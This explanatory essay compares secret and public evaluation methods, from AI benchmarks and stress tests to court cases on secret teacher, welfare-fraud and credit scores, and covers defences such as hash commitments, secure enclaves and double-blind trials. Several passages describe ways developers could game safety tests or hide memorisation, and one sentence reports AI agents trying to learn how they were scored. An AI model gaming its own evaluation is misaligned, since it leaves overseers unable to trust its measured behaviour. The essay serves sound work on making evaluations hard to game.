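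Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer collection of unsolved math problems. Developers can pay to use the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI promises on the collection's *FrontierMath* page to grant this access uniformly and never exclusively. Repeated checking is also less risky for these problems, because there is no answer key to copy and any proposal that passes a sound check has solved the problem.

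### Questions sent to a developer's servers

A developer can also see hidden questions without any special agreement when an evaluator sends them to the developer's computers, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private set. Other researchers have been less careful than ARC Prize and have sent test data to OpenAI under terms that allowed it to train on the data. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed published research that used OpenAI's models to identify which test data had been sent this way, and calls the practice "indirect data leaking". In some cases the researchers could have avoided it.

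When a model's trained parameters are public, an evaluator can reduce the risk of a leak by running the model on servers the developer doesn't control. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security". The service failed so often that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full set, which made the score less precise.

Evaluators may also have to protect the scoring method from the systems they test. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, judged that the AI agents involved in an incident that year had mainly been trying to learn how they were scored.

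### Evaluators that also sell training data

Some companies that keep private test sets also sell training data to the developers they rank. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. Such a company has a financial reason to design tests that suit its clients. It could also favour them unintentionally if its training data resembled its test questions, or if the same experts wrote the training answers and judged the test.

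Bansal and Maini simulated the last of these possibilities. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stand in for the experts at two rival companies. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and each "company" judged which answers were better:

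| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o | Preferred the copy trained on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude | 39.1% | 60.9% |

GPT-4o and Claude each rated their own copy above the other's, although neither copy had trained on the test questions. On a rating scale like Arena's, GPT-4o's copy led by 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge, and Claude's copy led by 81 points when Claude was the judge.

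The judges disagreed, but the experiment can't show which of them was biased. The copy trained on Claude's answers may really have been better, in which case GPT-4o's near-even verdict was the biased one. Human experts may also favor their own style less than language models do. Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers and keep the people who produce training data apart from those who run the tests. An evaluator can disclose its financial ties without revealing any test items. Epoch AI, for example, disclosed that xAI had paid it to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest problems. The model scored 2%, and Epoch said it would have published the result however the model performed.

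## Errors and unfairness that secrecy conceals

Epoch AI could disclose who had paid for a test without revealing its problems, but readers still had to trust that the problems were sound. In June 2026, 19 months after launching FrontierMath, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

When an evaluation method is hidden, its errors may go undetected, and a person with a bad grade may have no way to contest it. The method may also treat some groups worse than others, or depend on choices that the public would reject if it knew about them. Courts in the United States and Europe have considered these problems in cases about teachers, welfare claimants and a phone customer. In the cases about teachers and the phone customer, the secrecy protected a company's trade secret and was not meant to prevent gaming.

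### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district graded many teachers with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared how much the test scores of a teacher's pupils grew with the average growth across the state. It then divided the difference by its standard error and sorted the result into one of five ratings. Results below −2 received the lowest rating.

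A teacher could lose their job over a low score. Pupils' performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal in most of these years. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS withheld its code from both the school district and the teachers. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) reports that the district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so, and that the district conceded teachers could not reproduce them. An expert witness for the teachers could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would.

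A tiny mistake could change a rating. Suppose a teacher's pupils fall 3 points short of average growth. If the standard error is 1.49, the teacher scores −2.01 and gets the lowest rating. If it is 1.51, the score is −1.99 and the rating is one step higher. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because that would have meant paying to reanalyze every teacher's results, which could have changed other scores too. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to be sure of one.

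The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Their main claim was that the district could not fairly dismiss teachers over a score they had no means of checking. In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith denied the district's request to reject that claim without a trial. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court overturned their dismissals.

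Smith did not think SAS had to reveal its code. He wrote that the proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district could keep using a secret score or dismiss teachers based on a score, but not both.

The teachers lost their other claims. Smith held that a government may use a blunt measure, and that the policy was not too vague, because teachers knew a low score could lead to dismissal. His ruling supports a right to verify a score but not a right to know in advance how to raise it. The banks that sued the Federal Reserve asked for more, because they wanted to see the models before the test. In practice the two rights overlap if the formula stays the same, because the information that lets a teacher check last year's score also helps them predict the next one.

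The case never reached a final judgment. American School & University reported that the district settled and agreed not to use the method. The American Federation of Teachers said this would effectively end dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

Nobody showed that any particular teacher's score was wrong. SAS may have calculated every score correctly, but neither the teachers nor the district could check.

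### The Dutch fraud model

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to link their records on work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. A risk model then picked out people worth investigating. The government could keep a "risk report" on a person in a register for up to two years, and told the person about it only if they asked.

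Several civil society groups and two authors sued the state over SyRI, and a trade union federation joined them. The state did not want to reveal its risk indicators because it feared that people might game them by adapting their behaviour. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the government refused during the hearing to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI produced its conclusions. It did not persuade the court that the model had to be kept secret.

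The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) held that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found its use "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion on privacy. As in Houston, the remedy was to stop using the secret method. Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, notes that the government did not appeal.

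The case also shows how secrecy can hide bias. The government ran SyRI in particular neighbourhoods, including parts of Rotterdam and Haarlem. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 households on benefits, and 20 in each are cheating. If investigators use the system only in the first neighbourhood, they may find 20 cases there and none in the second. Their figures will then appear to confirm that the first has a fraud problem.

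Outsiders knew which neighbourhoods the government had chosen, so they could criticize that choice. Without access to the model, they couldn't tell whether it also treated similar households within a neighbourhood differently. Privacy First says that SyRI had discriminatory effects, but secrecy made them hard to measure.

### An explanation instead of the formula

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which provided the assessment, claimed that its method was a trade secret. It told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

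An Austrian court ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company gave her no more information, so she asked a court in Vienna to enforce the order. That court saw clear signs that the company had given her incorrect information, because the score it had disclosed indicated very good credit.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what the company had to reveal. The expert's list included:

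- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of other scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires less than the expert did in one respect, because the company does not have to hand over its algorithm. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in terms she can understand. A complex formula alone would not do that, but telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result may be enough.

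Trade secrets don't excuse a company from this duty. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. According to datenschutz notizen, Austrian law had generally denied people access where it would endanger a trade secret. The ruling does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

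An explanation of this kind can help people game a score. If a company tells an applicant that she would have passed with €500 more in her account on the day of the assessment, she can borrow the money from a friend and apply again. But if it tells her that she would have passed after three years at her current address, she can only wait. A large group of applicants could also work out much of the formula by comparing their explanations, as contestants can work out hidden answers from leaderboard scores. This would take far more effort than reading a published formula.

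Explaining to the customer why she failed also does little to reveal bias, because she can't tell from her own case whether the company gives women lower scores than men with the same finances.

### Why the tax audit formula stays secret

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives individual tax returns a computer score that predicts how likely an audit is to change the tax due. It develops the formula, known as the discriminant function or DIF, from audits of a random sample of returns. The IRS discloses this much but keeps the variables and their weights secret.

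Section 6103 of the federal tax code lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns for audit if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. Congress added the provision in 1981, after two taxpayers, Philip and Susan Long, used the Freedom of Information Act to seek data from the IRS's random audits.

Taxpayers could easily exploit the formula because they fill in many of the figures themselves. Suppose the score rose sharply when someone claimed charitable donations of more than 8% of their income. A person who earned $100,000 and gave away $2,000 could safely claim $7,900. At a tax rate of 22%, the false claim would save about $1,300.

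A high DIF score also doesn't decide what anyone owes. An auditor examines the return under published tax law, and the taxpayer can see the proposed change, dispute it within the IRS and then go to court. If the formula flags an honest taxpayer, the audit should end without a change. Houston teachers had no comparable second check, because the district treated the score itself as evidence of poor teaching.

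This can't be the whole explanation, since a SyRI report also led only to an investigation. But the Dutch government was linking records that people had given to different agencies for different purposes. The court treated this as an intrusion that the state had to justify, whatever the investigators later found.

The IRS can also check its own formula, because its random audits include returns with low scores and can show what the formula misses. Serious errors are therefore less likely to persist, although the public has to trust the IRS to look for them.

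### Choices hidden in a threshold

An agency that decides whom to investigate has to trade missing cheats against investigating honest people. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 households that receive a benefit are cheating. With a high threshold, the agency investigates 2,000 households and catches 600 of the cheats. With a lower one, it investigates 10,000 and catches 900. The lower threshold catches 300 more cheats but puts 7,700 more honest households through an investigation.

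Statistics can't show whether that is worth it. If the agency keeps both the threshold and the results secret, a few officials or a contractor will decide this without public debate. But the agency could publish these totals without helping anyone cheat, because they don't reveal what raises a household's score.

The aim an agency chooses can matter as much as the threshold. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn and colleagues, 2023) estimates from confidential tax records that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not consider race when it selects returns. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers.

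In the researchers' simulations of audits of these claimants, choosing the returns with the most underreported tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but trying to avoid audits that find nothing tended to. Both aims sound reasonable, and a person who received an audit notice could not have known which one the IRS was pursuing. The IRS uses several selection programs, so the study doesn't test the DIF formula alone. But it shows that the right to contest an audit, which makes secrecy easier to accept, doesn't protect a group from being audited too often.

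### Errors in hidden and public AI tests

Before Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and the organization paid bounties for finding mistakes. At the launch, Epoch AI reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, after human checks, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

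The benchmark had grown, and the later review may have counted smaller faults, which may explain part of the difference between 5% and 42%. The original reviewers also had a very hard job, since solving one problem could take a specialist days. At first, the models' results were little help in finding errors, because the best model solved fewer than 2% of the problems and a wrong answer key looked just like a problem that was too hard.

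These errors made AI look weaker than it was. If a third of the problems had faults that caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a model that solved everything would have scored only about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relaying Epoch AI's announcement, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. So the old scores were still fairly useful for comparing models, but a poor measure of how much difficult mathematics the models could do.

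Public tests have had similar faults. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024, after three software engineers had checked each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the whole set would be seriously faulty.

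The most common fault was a test that required details not given in the problem. In one case, a solution had to contain a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

This fault does more damage in a public test, because it favors models that have memorized the required name from the original solution. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model used a required setting that it had memorized from the software's release notes.

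OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public problems for closer review, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems overall were broken.

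Some of the tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. By then the best score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the problems were broken, a model could get at most 70 points from the sound ones, so at least 10 points of the best score would have come from broken problems.

| Test | Who could see the problems | Share with faults | Time from release to audit | Who published the audit |
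|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI and OpenAI, apart from a few public samples | 42% | 19 months | Epoch AI, its maker |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anyone | At least 16% | 18 months | OpenAI, its maker |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | Anyone | About 30% | Less than a year | OpenAI, a user |

These three cases don't show that faults last longer in hidden tests. The faults in FrontierMath lasted about as long as those in SWE-bench Verified, which anyone could inspect. The benchmarks also cover different subjects, and their auditors defined faults differently. All three audits appeared within five months, which suggests that better tools influenced the timing more than secrecy did. OpenAI says that AI models now make it practical to find flaws that were previously too costly to look for.

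The cases differ more clearly in who could find the faults. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a user posted an audit of 100 of its public problems and warned that many were badly flawed. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents, The Decoder reported. A reader also found a meaningless formula in one of FrontierMath's few public sample problems, and the problem's author confirmed the mistake. Only Epoch AI, its reviewers and OpenAI could have found such mistakes in the hidden problems. OpenAI had access to many of them because it had funded the benchmark.

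Although the test could be inspected, OpenAI kept its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro for more than four months after the user's warning. Publishing test problems can help only if someone reads them and the people who rely on the scores pay attention.

SWE-bench Pro's 858 held-out problems resemble the public ones covered by the audit, so they may have similar faults. If 30% of them were broken too, that would be about 257 problems, and outsiders could not identify them.

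### Stress test models that outsiders could not check

The makers of a programming test can ask engineers whether a solution works, but the best available check on a stress test model is to apply it to a past crisis. Only the Federal Reserve's own staff could do this properly while it kept the equations secret.

In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec (2018) argued that little was known about how accurate regulators' stress test models were because confidentiality prevented independent verification. Kupiec, an economist who had worked at the Federal Reserve Board, used data from the 2008 crisis to show how secret, inaccurate models could lead to a costly misuse of banks' resources. For example, if a model projects losses of 8% on small business loans that would lose only 5%, a bank with $10 billion of them may have to hold $300 million of capital that it doesn't need for those loans,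 and may respond by lending less to small businesses.

This shows what harm inaccurate models could do, but not that the Federal Reserve's models were inaccurate. Outsiders lacked the information to tell whether they were.

Because the regulator had published the equations for the mortgage model in its test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Frame and colleagues could reconstruct the model, measure its errors and identify the variables it lacked. But disclosure did not ensure that anyone would do this in time, and their study appeared seven years after the companies failed.

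### How often gaming justifies secrecy

Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, two law professors, argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that institutions exaggerate the danger of gaming. They believe people can game a decision in only a narrow range of situations, even when they know a lot about how it works. Whether they can depends on three questions:

- How closely do the measured facts match what the decision-maker really cares about?
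- How easily can people change those facts?
- Would the changes lead to wrong decisions?

One of SyRI's forerunners shows when there is a good case for secrecy. From 2005, Dutch officials used water consumption to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Water use is only a rough guide to how many people live in a home, and anyone can increase it by leaving a tap running. If officials had announced how much water they expected a household to use, some claimants could have misled them at almost no cost.

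Much of SyRI's other data came from official records of jobs, taxes and property, which are harder to fake. If someone changed these records by taking a job and declaring the income, the government would have no reason to object. Cofone and Strandburg's argument therefore suggests that the Dutch government could have revealed more of the model while keeping a few sensitive indicators secret.

Fear of gaming would also have been a weak defence for Houston. A teacher with the EVAAS code would still have had to raise pupils' test scores, and teachers could teach to the test without it. The code might have helped some teachers avoid pupils for whom the program predicted poor results, but teachers usually have limited control over who is in their classes.

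Defenders of secrecy can reply that banks and AI developers are much better at gaming than welfare claimants or teachers. Both employ experts who could search a published method for the easiest way to raise a score. An evaluator may discover which parts are easy to exploit only after publishing them, when it is too late to hide them.

The Kenyan experiment gives some support to each side. The people the researchers consulted overestimated how easily participants could change their phone behaviour, but the researchers underestimated how much accuracy they would lose by revealing the rule.

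The risk of gaming is a good reason to hide a bank model's treatment of hedges or the questions in an AI test, but not to hide how many innocent people an agency's fraud model flags or how many wrong answers a benchmark's makers have found in it.

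## Ways to check a test without publishing it

When an agency publishes how many innocent people its model flags, or a benchmark's makers report their own error rate, outsiders still have to take the figure on trust. Evaluators and computer scientists have devised several ways for outsiders to check more for themselves while at least part of the test stays hidden.

### A public rule with hidden questions

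The simplest design is to publish the scoring rule and withhold the questions, as ARC Prize does. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, does something similar with AILuminate, a test of chatbot safety. AILuminate uses prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the full grading rule. A chatbot's grade depends on its share of unsafe answers divided by the share for a reference system. The reference share is the worse of the two best results among small models with openly available parameters. Suppose the reference system gives unsafe answers to 240 of the 12,000 official prompts. A chatbot with 120 unsafe answers gets "Very Good", one with 121 gets "Good", and one with 720 gets "Poor".

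Anyone who knows the counts can check the grade, and critics can argue about the thresholds. But outsiders can't check whether those 120 answers were really unsafe, because MLCommons hides both the prompts and the AI models that judge the answers. A developer with access to these models could build them into its chatbot and block every answer they would rate as unsafe. The chatbot would get a perfect score but could still give unsafe answers that the models miss.

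The judges also often mark safe answers as unsafe, because Ghosh and colleagues tuned them to miss as few unsafe answers as possible. The uncertainty can span more than one grade. Part of the error cancels out because the judges make similar mistakes with the reference system, but outsiders can't measure how much is left.

### A practice set beside the official one

MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 English prompts from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can use the practice set to look for weaknesses, while MLCommons keeps the official set for grading. Anyone can download 1,200 of the practice prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues say the rest are available on request.

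MLCommons designed the practice and official prompt sets to be statistically equivalent, so comparing a chatbot's results on the two can reveal gaming. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points, so a one-point gap is strong evidence that the developer tuned the chatbot to the practice prompts.

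The absence of a gap is less informative, because a developer that trains on the practice set will also improve on official prompts written in the same style, even if the chatbot remains unsafe with real users. MLCommons also let its suppliers write some prompts as variations on a single "seed". If the random draw put variations of one seed in both sets, the practice set reveals part of the official one.

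MLCommons tries to deter such gaming with rules. A developer may not tune its chatbot to selectively refuse the tested topics, and the version it advertises must have the same settings as the tested one. Violations can lead to a permanent ban, but MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to find them.

The official prompts aren't fully private either. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes agreements under which AI companies let the prompts through their abuse filters, so the companies' computers receive them.

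According to MLCommons, the BenchRisk assessment gave AILuminate 75 points out of 100 for longevity, or how well a benchmark should keep its value over time, compared with a median of 5 for 26 benchmarks. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* explains that BenchRisk's list of possible failures began with problems that the makers of an earlier MLCommons benchmark had found in their own work. They designed AILuminate to fix those problems, so its high score is partly expected. BenchRisk also rates the precautions a benchmark's makers have taken, not how much gaming those precautions prevented.

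### Questions that expire

An evaluator can also hide new questions for a limited time and then publish them. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe a test of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills with about 1,000 questions. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, so that the whole test would change in about six months. They withhold new questions for one month, then publish them with the models' answers.

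Outsiders can therefore look for faulty questions while those questions still count. A developer also can't have trained a model on questions written after the model was finished.

But about five sixths of the questions are public at any time. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions without having seen them and has memorized all the public ones. It scores 100% on five sixths of the test and 60% on the rest, or about 93% overall. An evaluator would have to report the score on the private sixth separately to expose this.

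New questions can also be based on older ones. Some of LiveBench's mathematics questions are reworded problems from school competitions held up to 11 months earlier, so a model may have trained on the originals.

Renewing a test's questions makes scores harder to compare over time. White and colleagues replace the oldest and easiest tasks first, so a model's score can fall even if the model hasn't changed. They planned to test every listed model on the new questions each month, so they wanted to list no more than 50. The leaderboard was still in use when *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, analysed results for 58 models.

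LiveBench can do this partly because a computer can generate many of its questions from fresh material, for example by adding spelling mistakes to a new scientific abstract. FrontierMath's problems take far more work to write. An evaluator with questions like these can use them for years and publish them after retiring the test. Outsiders can then check whether the test was sound, but perhaps too late for anyone it harmed. If a Houston teacher could check a score only after the district had stopped using the test, they might already have lost their job.

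MLCommons plans to retire AILuminate prompts when the data show that they no longer distinguish well between chatbots, rather than on a fixed schedule. It also plans to record who wrote each prompt and why it was included in the test. Such a record can make a hidden test more accountable, as long as someone independent can read it.

### An auditor who sees the questions

An independent auditor can inspect questions that are still in use without making them public. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, calculate how many the auditor needs to see. If a share *a* of the questions is sound, the chance that *k* questions picked at random are all sound is about

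aᵏ

If 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no faults is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. An auditor who finds no faults in 100 questions can therefore be fairly confident that at least 95% of the test is sound.

But a good benchmark would often fail an audit that allows no faults. Even if 99% of its questions were sound, a sample of 100 would be faultless only 37% of the time. The auditor would do better to report the number of faults. Five in a sample of 100, for example, would suggest that about 2% to 11% of all the questions are faulty.

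The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every fault. If the 42% of FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed were faulty from the start, a random sample of ten would have had a more than 99% chance of including at least one. Yet Epoch AI's early reviews found a much lower error rate. Unless most of the errors were introduced later, the reviewers missed many of them, and a larger sample would not have helped much.

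Auditing a small benchmark also exposes much of the test to the auditor. A sample of 100 would include most of the 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2's private set. The auditor therefore has to be trustworthy, and should preferably not sell training data to the companies whose models are tested.

An auditor with full access could have tested the Federal Reserve's secret models, for instance by applying them to the 2008 crisis and publishing the size of the errors. This would have answered Kupiec's complaint, but it would not have helped a bank contest its own result unless the auditor also reviewed individual cases, as courts can under the European ruling on credit scores.

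### A fingerprint published in advance

An auditor can't be sure that the evaluator will use the questions it submitted for inspection. To prevent a switch, Rajore and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a locked box. The evaluator can later open the box to show what is inside but cannot change the contents.

One way to make a commitment is with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or find a second file with the same fingerprint, in any practical amount of time.

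Suppose an evaluator publishes a separate fingerprint for each of 500 questions in January and tests several models in June. A model from a company that pays the evaluator does badly on question 212, so the evaluator quietly rewrites that question and tests the models again. When the evaluator publishes the questions in December, anyone can compute the fingerprint of question 212 and see that it doesn't match the one from January. Before December, an auditor can ask to see 100 of the questions and check them against their fingerprints, while the other 400 stay secret.

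The evaluator has to add a long random number to each question before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise an outsider could guess a question, compute the fingerprint of the guess and see whether it matched. Guessing would be especially easy if an answer key contained only "yes" or "no".

Publishing a file's fingerprint also proves that the file existed by that date. If Epoch AI had routinely published fingerprints, readers would have noticed in December 2024 that its unfinished FrontierMath hold-out set had none.

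The Federal Reserve could have published a fingerprint of its secret models before each stress test and revealed the models years later. Banks could then have confirmed that staff had not altered the models after seeing the results, without having learned anything in advance that helped them game the test.

A fingerprint doesn't show whether the questions are good, and it doesn't stop them from leaking. A dishonest evaluator could also publish fingerprints of 20 tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient results. This is the same trick as publishing the best of 27 model variants. To prevent it, the evaluator would have to announce beforehand which fingerprint belonged to which test.

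### Testing a model without seeing it

If a developer handed over its model, an evaluator could test it without sending questions to the developer's computers, but developers rarely do this because a competitor could copy the model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the organizers of a recent trial knew of no developer that had given an outside evaluator a leading model just to protect a benchmark.

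Rajore and colleagues tested two ways around this. The first is secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Addition shows the basic idea. Suppose the evaluator's secret number is 7 and the developer's is 5:

1. The evaluator splits 7 into 31 and −24, keeps the 31 and sends the −24.
2. The developer splits 5 into 17 and −12, keeps the 17 and sends the −12.
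3. The evaluator adds 31 and −12 to get 19, and the developer adds 17 and −24 to get −7.
4. They combine 19 and −7 to get 12, the sum of the secret numbers.

The numbers the two sides exchange look random. In an evaluation, they combine their shares only at the end, so they learn the model's score but not the billions of numbers that went into it. If they computed only a single sum, each side could work out the other's number by subtracting its own from the result. Multiplication needs extra messages, and a language model performs an enormous number of multiplications.

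The second way is to run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a computer with hardware-encrypted memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. Both sides send their secrets to the enclave, which releases only the result.

Rajore and colleagues measured both methods with Llama-2-7B, a small language model, on a test of 5,153 questions. For comparison, they also ran the test on an ordinary computer, as a third party trusted by both sides could do:

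| Method | Time per question | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added only about 1% to the time, although it added 18% for a much smaller language model. Multi-party computation was more than 200 times slower and sent almost 39 GB of data per question. Its advantage is that neither side has to trust a chip maker. But its most efficient versions assume that both sides run the agreed program faithfully.

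Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add a record that the public can check. Their procedure works like this:

1. The enclave starts from publicly known software. Its chip signs a fingerprint of that software, which proves to both sides what is running.
2. The developer and the auditor encrypt the model and the test so that only this enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
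4. It publishes a signed statement that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions.

A customer who later uses the model through such an enclave can confirm that it is the model that got the published score. This check prevents the developer from testing a cautious version and then selling a different one, and it would also enforce one of MLCommons's rules.

Their prototype was slow because the enclaves they used had no graphics processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. They also had to compress the model, which lowered its accuracy on one test from 58.9% to 51.4%. Rajore and colleagues' results suggest that newer hardware removes most of this overhead.

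Both sides still have to trust the company that makes the enclave, and researchers have found ways to attack several types. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the test on several companies' hardware makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because one faulty enclave is enough to leak them.

### The 2026 trial with Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a company's own advanced model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the test prompts and the evaluators could not see the model. Google had previously protected outside prompts through contracts and by not logging them, so evaluators had to trust it to keep its word.

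AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reserve prompts from AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

Encryption alone would not have been enough, because an enclave normally protects one customer from the owner of the computer, and here the evaluator and the developer had to be protected from each other. The evaluator's program could copy the model into its results, and the developer's could save the prompts. Under the procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), each side therefore reviews and approves the other's code before anything runs. The side that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. But either side may black out parts of its code, which makes the review less reliable.

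The trial went further than one OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the earlier trial used GPT-2 and a set of biology questions, both already public, so there were no secrets to protect.

But Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family and ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many. The test also ran on Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators were relying on Intel's and NVIDIA's chips to block Google's access to its own computers. The announcement doesn't compare scores inside and outside the enclave, so it doesn't show how much gaming the method prevents.

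A double-blind test also prevents the developer from checking its results for errors, the same problem the Houston teachers had. Google could not see the prompts or Gemini's responses. If AILuminate's judges had marked a safe response as unsafe, Google would have had no way to find the mistake. An auditor could look for such errors on the developer's behalf, but would need to see both the prompts and the responses.

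Nor does an enclave prevent a developer from learning through repeated scores, so the evaluator still needs a safeguard such as the Ladder.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also agreed to work with OpenMined on secure evaluations. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

### Public questions with random answers

Ishida and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2025. The evaluator publishes all the questions but writes each to have more than one correct answer, then picks one at random for the answer key. This doesn't prevent anyone from memorizing the key, but it can help the evaluator detect that someone has.

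For example, a question might ask for a prime number between 12 and 18. Both 13 and 17 are correct, and the evaluator tosses a coin to decide which one goes in the answer key. Even a model that can solve every question cannot predict the coin toss, so it will match the key about half the time. On a test of 1,000 such questions, a model that solves them all without access to the key will usually score between 47% and 53%. It has less than one chance in 1,000 of scoring above 55%, so a model that scores 60% almost certainly had access to the key.

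The method is less effective with weaker models. If a model can solve a share *s* of the questions and has memorized a share *m* of the key, it will score about

m + (1 − m) × s/2

The table shows what happens when a model memorizes 20% of the key:

| Questions the model can solve | Honest score | Score after memorizing 20% of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 35% | 48% |
| 40% | 20% | 36% |

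Only the first model scores above the 50% ceiling. The second model would have to memorize more than 23% of the key to be caught. Doubling its score of 48% to estimate its real ability would suggest that it can solve 96% of the questions, when it can solve only 70%.

A developer can also avoid detection by working out its own answers to the public questions and training the model on those. The model would then score about 50%, like a perfect model that hadn't trained on the test, because the developer never used the key. The developer could also train the model on the key but make it miss enough questions to stay below the ceiling.

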